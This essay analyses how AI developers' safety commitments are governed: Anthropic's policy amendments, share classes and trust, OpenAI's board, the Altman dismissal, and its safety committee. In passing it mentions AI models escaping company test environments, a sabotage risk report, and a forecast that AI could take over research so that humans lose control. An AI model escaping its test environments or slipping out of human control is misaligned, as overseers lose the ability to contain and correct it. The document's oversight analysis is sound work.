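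The date of each change can be compared with product launches and with what the company had recently learned about its models. The March 2025 version came about seven weeks before Anthropic launched its first ASL-3 model, when the dropped commitment would have fallen due. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to establish. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks after the report.

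Anthropic had been planning the rewrite for a long time, so version 3.0 was not a hasty reaction to one model, though the dates might suggest it. The company had also already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served much of the same purpose as the formal case. Still, a change shortly before a launch is a reason to read the company's explanation closely and ask whether it would have made the same change if the model had been a year from release.

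It is harder to find out who approved a change. The RSP names the board, but a reader also needs to know when the directors voted, what the trust advised and whether anyone dissented. For version 3.0, Mowshowitz could find out only that the board had approved it "very recently". A developer could provide most of this information by printing the date of the vote and a paragraph from the trust at the front of each new version.

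Finally, insiders knew about the change well before the public did. Thomas recalls that a wide range of Anthropic staff could join discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text circulated widely for at least three months before publication. The public got the new policy on the day it took effect. For about a year, job applicants and lawmakers could read a duty to pause while people inside the company were already discussing how to replace it. Even 60 days' notice would have let those applicants and lawmakers object while the old text was still in force.

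The same method can show that a developer kept its word. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls non-binding, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals it has completed or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to do the same work. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. The company judged its own success, but because the original wording is still available, anyone can check that it did not lower the goal before declaring it complete.

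A promise outside any framework may have no amendment rule. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable. He says Anthropic hopes to formalise such steps over time. The waiting period is not in version 3.4 of the RSP, so the rule requiring a board vote, consultation with the trust and a published changelog does not apply to it. Amodei could shorten it to seven days without any of them.

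## Whether a board can overrule the chief executive

Amodei can shorten his waiting period alone because he has not given the board a say in it. A board can stop a chief executive from making such changes alone. The legal form of that restriction determines how long it lasts, and the directors' ability to enforce it depends on what they know and how much disruption they will accept.

### What a board can bind

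Directors can put a safety commitment into any of four legal forms. Under Delaware law, these differ mainly in who has to agree before the company can drop the commitment.

| Form | Who can undo it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors, at any later meeting | A new majority can repeal it on its first day, without telling the public |
| Bylaw | The stockholders, and also the directors if the charter allows it, as most do | Directors who can amend a bylaw alone are hardly more bound than by a resolution |
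| Charter provision | The directors and the stockholders, who must both vote for the change | A controlling stockholder may be glad to agree |
| Contract with an outsider | The company and the outsider together | The outsider may waive it, or settle for money after a breach |

The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes partly from a "unanimous written consent" of 15 September 2024. Delaware boards need unanimity when they act in writing without a meeting, but a simple majority can normally repeal the resolution at the next meeting, so it can be less durable than the word "unanimous" suggests.

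The word "charter" can also mislead because it can refer to two OpenAI documents. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on the company's website. It contains the pledge, which Amodei had pressed for, to help a leading rival instead of competing with it. The company's legal charter is its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the company's move away from nonprofit control, points out that the pledge does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate.

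Delaware law also limits how far directors can commit themselves to future decisions. The statute makes the board responsible for managing the company, and a director who promised in 2026 to vote a certain way in 2028 could not base that vote on the facts at the time. Stockholders would also gain little by electing new directors if the old ones had already made the important decisions.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998). A company facing a hostile bid had adopted a rule that barred any newly elected board, for six months, from lifting the company's takeover defence to deal with the bidder. The court struck down the rule because it took away, even for a short time, a power the statute gives every board.

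Ordinary contracts are still valid, even though they restrict later directors. A board can sign a ten-year lease or pay a laboratory to test its next five models. Problems arise when a contract gives someone else the board's own responsibilities. Delaware's legislature loosened the limits on such contracts in 2024, after a judge struck down an agreement that let an investment bank's founder veto much of its board's work. A company may now promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body.

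A nonprofit that owns shares in an AI developer can hold a veto over releases by contract. A testing laboratory that owns no shares could be less sure that such a contract would hold, so it should probably ask for a provision in the charter.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A board's strongest power over a chief executive is dismissal, and OpenAI's directors used it in November 2023. Their board ran a nonprofit that had no owners and controlled the commercial company. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on it. A majority of the six directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval, and on Friday 17 November four of them did. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. They said in their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

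Some of their doubts concerned safety approvals. According to Hagey in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in late 2022 that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that in 2023 Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that impression.

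More of the directors' reasoning came out in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial ended in a verdict for Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, that senior managers had raised concerns, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

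Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it needed none. David Schizer, a former law school dean and a paid expert for Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer assumed the lawyer's account was true, so his opinion is not evidence of what Altman did.

In 2023 the directors did not give the public any of this detail. They made Murati interim chief executive and told Microsoft minutes before the announcement. McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By Sunday, Murati and other managers were pressing for Altman's return. The board replaced Murati that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch.

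On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at the company. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees of jobs. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

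Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Two new directors joined him, the software executive Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had dismissed him without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting him respond.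 Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. The finding about safety may also be narrower than it sounds, because a board can believe that a particular product is safe and still object that its chief executive gives it unreliable information about safety reviews. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes the dismissal as a response to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, particularly on AI safety, and this account is compatible with a loss of trust.

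### No real power, or power badly used

One explanation for the reversal is that the board never had real power over Altman. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his removal put that money at risk. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and could hire its staff. The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but they could not stop employees from doing the same work elsewhere. On this view, better preparation would have made little difference.

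The other explanation is that the directors had the power and used it badly. They dismissed a popular chief executive without giving an example of what he had done wrong, and chose a successor whose support for the decision lasted less than a weekend. Shear later said publicly that the board had not acted over a specific safety disagreement, which gave employees even less reason to accept the loss. WilmerHale's findings about the lack of warning and inquiry fit this explanation.

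Toner answered part of that criticism in 2024, when she said the directors kept their plan secret because they were sure Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. If she is right, they could hardly have consulted Microsoft or a wide group of managers without Altman finding out and working against them. But they could still have prepared a publishable account of their evidence without telling anyone in advance.

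Both explanations are probably partly right. A board with published evidence and a committed successor might have kept enough staff to carry on, but it would still have faced an investor able to rehire the rest. The directors had a legal right to refuse the employees' demands, and Toner reportedly told managers that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, but her colleagues would not go that far. A board that can prevail only by losing the company's staff will not use its power to delay a launch by three weeks. For that, it needs a smaller power that staff are more likely to tolerate.

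### From an advisory committee to an independent one

The first version of the SSC could not overrule the chief executive. OpenAI formed it on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five of the company's technical managers were also members, including the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine members were therefore Altman or people who worked for him.

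After reviewing OpenAI's safeguards for 90 days, the SSC recommended, among other things, that it become an independent oversight committee. OpenAI announced the change in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman left the committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

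The new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. The company's leaders would brief the committee on test results for major models, and the committee would meet regularly with safety and security staff. Those meetings matter because the directors in 2023 had relied heavily on what Altman told them.

### The restructuring of October 2025

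According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's dismissal and return in 2023 also started OpenAI's effort to restructure. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have spent its money on health care, education and science.

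The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, both pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a version in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions. OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with similar terms. The table shows the conditions most relevant to whether the board can overrule management.

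| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What the terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them | Nearly all the directors may sit on both boards |
| Purpose | On safety and security, directors consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests | Which decisions count as safety and security issues |
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety-related actions | How the right works, since the memorandum leaves the details to the contract |
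| Halting | The SSC can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | Whether it can halt training or internal use |
| Information | The SSC's chair attends all the corporation's board meetings and receives what its directors receive | What happens if management does not tell the directors either |
| Support | The corporation gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | How many people, if any, work for the SSC |
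| Changes | The attorneys general get advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | They can object, but the terms do not require their consent |

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, not to the corporation that builds and sells the models. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). If so, the attorneys general mainly made those powers harder to withdraw. The directors could once have ended them with a vote that nobody outside noticed, but they would now have to notify two state governments first. OpenAI also cannot terminate the California memorandum without the state's written consent.

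Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance three considerations, but the condition about purpose removes that requirement on safety matters. The company's need for revenue is therefore not a proper reason for a director to vote for a launch they think is too dangerous. *Not For Private Gain* supports this change but faults the condition for not clearly covering decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

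It is unclear whether the approval right amounts to a veto. The memorandum calls the right "effective" and requires it to be "consistent with current practice". In 2024, that practice was for managers to brief the committee, which could then delay a release. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote before the restructuring, does not mention an approval right. The contract between the Foundation and the corporation should settle the question, but OpenAI had not published it by September 2026.

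The contract also has an unusual weakness because the company and the nonprofit that are party to it have mostly the same directors. The people who could waive the promise are therefore largely the people who made it. OpenAI must promptly send the attorneys general any material amendment, which would reveal a waiver written into the contract but not a committee that never refused anything.

### What the committee has done with its power

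Critics doubted from the start that the committee would refuse anything. Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was a reasonable view of the recent public record in October 2025. Days later, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

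Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, and that some of those requests had delayed a release too. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee's power works. He gave it under oath, but OpenAI, as the defendant, had an interest in showing that its nonprofit was in control. The quoted testimony does not include the names of the models, the length of the delays or what the company had to fix. It may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

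The committee's role in the larger events of 2026 is less clear. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether it had heard about earlier escapes from the company's test environments. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also cannot be counted as a recorded use of the committee's power, because NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) does not mention the committee.

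The committee also appears to have had no staff. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, describes it as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. In September 2026, the coalition also found no public sign of dedicated staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

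If the Foundation and the corporation disagree about what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, the California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide, so the law does not explain this shortage. The board could, for example, insist on ten analysts for the SSC if it could justify the number. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, which would have to pay for the analysts.

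### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will not take part in the center's work on OpenAI or in its evaluations of any company's models.

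In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he thinks AI could soon take over AI research itself and speed it up so much that people permanently lose control of the resulting systems. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and calls these estimates subjective. He does not believe that OpenAI or the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

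Christiano adds that his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the public should judge developers by behaviour and results it can verify. This is sensible advice, and it also applies to his own appointment. A member with his expertise can ask better questions about a safety test, and people would probably believe him if he resigned in protest. But he has only one vote on the committee, and the public rarely learns how the committee votes.

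The appointment also satisfied a condition of the restructuring, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had promised that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, notes that the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remain on the SSC, it now has five members, three of whom also owe duties to the corporation.

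Money could influence the committee too. At the restructuring, the Foundation received a stake worth about $130 billion and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. But the Foundation's directors cannot keep that money, so their personal investments may create a more serious conflict of interest. The *Report Card* cites trial documents showing that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

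### Signs that a board can use its power

A board needs information that does not pass through the chief executive. A good sign is a written rule that lets directors question the people who ran a safety test and see the raw results, and lets those people answer without permission. In 2023 an independent director learned from an employee in a corridor that a safety review had been missed. OpenAI had already dismissed Korbak and colleagues when they wrote their letter to its Safety and Security Committee, among others.

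A board also needs staff whom the chief executive cannot reassign. Kolter runs a university department and Christiano has a government post. If five members each worked one day a week, they would do the work of one full-time employee. METR's evaluators did the work of about two and a half full-time employees for eleven weeks to produce one report on Anthropic. A board that relies on managers for its analysis can still refuse a release, but it will seldom know enough to be confident in refusing.

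A board can easily check its own succession plan, but outsiders would struggle to do so. Before removing a chief executive, the board should have chosen a successor who can take over that day, has seen the evidence and has agreed to defend the decision. OpenAI's directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days after dismissing Altman. Murati, the first, had supplied some of the evidence against him but then joined the effort to bring him back. A plan should therefore settle whether the successor will stay if most managers object.

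The board should also know how much opposition from staff, suppliers and investors the company could survive. Directors can work out how many months of cash it has, and whether a change of chief executive could lead its computing supplier to withdraw or a planned share sale to collapse. They can write some protection into contracts beforehand, for example by requiring a supplier to continue for a year. They cannot stop employees from resigning, but they can publish their reasons for the dismissal on the first day, so that staff don't hear only the executive's account.

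How much resistance a board meets also depends on what it is trying to do. Two delays reportedly met none, but a dismissal nearly caused most employees to leave. Halting a major model for six months would meet a level of resistance somewhere between these. OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, would increase what employees and investors stand to lose from a halt.

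## Who chooses and removes the board

Anyone who can replace enough directors can get a board's decision to halt a model reversed. If a board of seven votes four to three to hold a model back for six months, replacing one of the four can be enough to reverse the decision at the next meeting. Directors who know this may never vote for the halt. To rely on a board's promise, we need to know who elects and can remove each director, and who can change those rules.

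At OpenAI, a nonprofit parent holds all the power to choose and remove the board. Anthropic divides that power among trustees, founders and employees, and changed the division when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic closed its public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares, at $83 each, on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). It has five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

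| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders, including the founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
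| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The members of the founders' company, which the filings call Founder LLC, are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct the Class F vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Several of the founders are Anthropic executives, so they help choose part of the board that oversees them.

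Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. They would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which carry part of the other 49.9%. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the outcome. The founders lose the 50.1% once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days.

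### Replacing a director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors and the general vote the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the final prospectus. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win all three elections. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these three seats. Anthropic had not named anyone for the third when Reuters saw a draft of the filing in September, according to the Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

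The founders' 50.1% would not count in a vote to remove Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and one of the trust's directors. The trust could remove him by voting its single share. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can be sure of filling only three on its own.

Four out of seven is the narrowest possible majority, and a single vacancy removes it. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, reports that the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided an evenly split vote on whether to delay a launch.

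The vacancy, which had lasted at least four months, also suggests that the trust does not replace directors quickly. The trust can't tell its directors how to vote, so if one sides with management, its only remedy is to replace that director. Replacing directors could be effective against a board that keeps ignoring a promise, but it is probably too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

### Amending the charter

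Four directors can approve a charter amendment, and the founders can then pass it with their 50.1% of the stockholder vote wherever a simple majority is enough. If a provision required two-thirds, the founders would also need about a third of the Class A votes.

The trust's four directors and the founders can each block a change to the charter, so neither group can add or remove a safety commitment there without the other's agreement. Anthropic has not protected its Responsible Scaling Policy this way.

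Delaware law gives the trust some further protection. Holders of a class of stock must normally approve, in a separate vote, any amendment that would adversely change that class's powers. Since the trust holds the only Class T share, the founders and the board cannot use an ordinary amendment to take away its seats without its consent. They would need a special procedure for overruling the trustees.

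### Overruling or ending the trust

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it called the trust an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough majorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

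Critics thought this gave stockholders too much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. At the time, outsiders could not tell how large the required stockholder majorities were.

The 85% figure that people still quote comes from an earlier charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reproduces the clause, under which holders of 85% of the general voting power (not counting the trust's own stock) could act. A set of separate majorities could also act, including 75% of the voting preferred stock outside the earliest series. Preferred stock is the kind that private investors had bought.

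Anthropic later replaced that charter. The version that loops read in October 2026 contained no way to override the trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Loops concluded that any procedure for dismantling the trust must be in the trust's founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The public offering again changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October registration statement as allowing the founders to do so if the employees join them. This fits the creation of Class E, whose holders have no claim on profits and vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz's reading is a better guide today than the 85% clause, which was written for a private company whose investors held voting preferred stock.

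On this reading, four founders could direct the Class F vote, and employees would supply the rest of the support needed. Neither the trustees nor the public stockholders could stop them. How hard this would be depends on how large a majority of employees the charter requires, so anyone who relies on the trust should check that number and which of the trust's powers the vote can remove.

If an 85% general vote were still required, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own. The new arrangement reduces the influence of outside investors, who have the most obvious financial reason to abolish a trust that delays products. But it relies on employees to resist the founders, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees may care more about the trust, or have less to lose, but their interests are still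 tied to the company's.

The trust therefore passes the tenure check against public investors and supplier-shareholders, but it passes against the founders only if enough employees would refuse to go along with them.

### How trustees are chosen and what they learn

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors. According to Zinner, they elect them by majority vote to one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee.

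Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that oversees board nominations. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", which Anthropic is because the trust controls its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic used this exemption to put her on the committee. The right to notice gives management time to object to a candidate before the trustees vote, but no power to veto one.

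Because terms are short, a majority of trustees can also remove a colleague by not renewing their term. At the time of the offering, when one of the five seats was empty, three trustees could do this and choose the new trustee.

Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is still on the trust, and he chairs it. Another, Paul Christiano, is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of the members' careers, although Fontaine and Stubbs have relevant national security experience. Trustees without a background in AI safety depend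 more on what Anthropic tells them.

The trust has a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the trust. Loops gives two examples from the charter in force in October: transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees could presumably use the time to press their directors to object, or to replace them if the notice is long enough to find new directors.

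Apart from their role in Risk Reports, the trustees have little formal power over the company's work. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust can block a few such decisions, but it has no general veto over releases.

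The distinction matters when people credit the trustees with a particular decision. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. The Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted lists this among the company's safety decisions and does not mention the trustees. If the trustees argued for the limited release, they did so as advisers, and it would be hard to tell how much their advice mattered unless management had first wanted something else.

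### Founders who control the whole board

Founders have more power at several of Anthropic's rivals. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through similar shares. Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg can replace every director alone, and Page and Brin can if they vote together. But Alphabet's founders lose the extra votes on any ten-vote share they sell, whereas the power of Anthropic's Class F share does not shrink as its founders sell stock.

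The White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent board committee. At Meta, Zuckerberg can replace every member of that committee, which weakens it. Even if the members were conscientious and he never interfered, they would know that he could remove them for halting a model he wanted to release.

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, and Reuters reported that the company's public offering concentrated power in his hands. If Musk promises that xAI will not release a certain model, he plainly has the authority to keep the promise, but no one else at either company is in a good position to make him. xAI's own legal purpose offers no help. It began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024.

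A controlling founder can also resist stockholders who ask for more safety, so freeing a company from its investors does not always make it more careful. The Reuters report cites Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years the company had fought activist stockholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings, and their proposals could not pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

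### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself

DeepMind sought independent governance after it already had an owner. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the deal. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would give such a board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Google never disclosed the board's members.

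DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more autonomy from Google. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, they proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told staff that spring that the talks had ended. The newspaper also reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

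Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived a debt of £1.1 billion that year. A company that spends this much on research will not readily give up control of the results. DeepMind's researchers had some bargaining power because they could leave, but the laboratory could not have kept its computing power or intellectual property without Google's consent.

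In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which made a separation even harder. In 2014 the founders could still refuse to sell, and they might have done better by insisting then on shares that elected directors. Anthropic created its trust's shares in 2023, while it was raising money and investors could accept the terms or decline to invest.

### Mission guardians and Ben & Jerry's

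Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit parent mission guardians, bodies that are supposed to hold a for-profit company to its stated purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that they prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. They do not think Anthropic has resolved the tension between profit and mission.

A guardian that can be ended by a known process with a high threshold could be more stable than a supposedly permanent one that everyone has a reason to undermine. A body that nobody can remove may become incompetent or pursue its own ideas in ways that harm other people, and investors who fear this may refuse to fund the company or try to weaken the guardian. Fortune carries a warning that if OpenAI's structure hurts its planned share sale, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025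 agreement.

The argument fits Anthropic less well now than it did in June, when Fortune published its article before the public offering. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust and outside investors cannot, that power protects the people who run the company from trustees they dislike and no longer protects the investors whose confidence it was supposed to win.

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker, is a long-running test of a guardian with limited powers. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, the contract kept the board to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever appointed the chief executive and had the final say on money and operations.

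The arrangement held for about two decades, until pursuing the mission became expensive. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December.

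The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over the war in Gaza. In 2025 it said Unilever had removed the brand's chief executive for supporting its activism, without the consultation the contract required. After Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, in December 2025 the new parent introduced term limits that forced out the board's long-serving chair.

Both sides can cite this history. The board had a written contract and was willing to go to court, advantages that most AI safety bodies lack. But the parent controlled the assets, appointed the chief executive and finally changed the rules for serving on the board. Investors can point out that the board imposed real costs on the company through a decision the company's owners had not agreed with.

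Anthropic's trust has a stronger position because it elects a majority of the board, and the board chooses the chief executive. But outside enforcement of the trust is weaker. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company, and groups of stockholders with enough shares, can enforce the trust agreement. The designers don't mention the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to consider.

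### Trustees or founders

Anthropic's case for a trust begins with the people its decisions may harm. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but a potential victim of an AI-assisted attack usually has no contract with the developer and cannot charge it for the risk. Ordinary stockholders have little reason to elect directors who take that person into account. Trustees without a financial interest might elect such directors, and they can also stay calm when the share price falls.

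Trustees have less to lose than the founders, which might make them more willing to give up revenue but less willing to spend months learning how a model works or to provoke a fight with people they rely on for information. The trust has never publicly forced Anthropic to change course. Management may have anticipated the trust's objections, or the trust may have made few.

The case for founder control is that the founders understand the technology and have shown some willingness to forgo profit. In the draft filing, Anthropic says it chose not to build image and video generators so it could use its compute for research and safety. Its founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A group of seven that has stayed together since leaving OpenAI may be less erratic than a single controlling founder, and a hostile buyer cannot outvote them.

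Investors often accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't show that founder control caused the better returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand more votes. They are even weaker evidence about safety, because a company can raise its share price by taking risks that fall on others.

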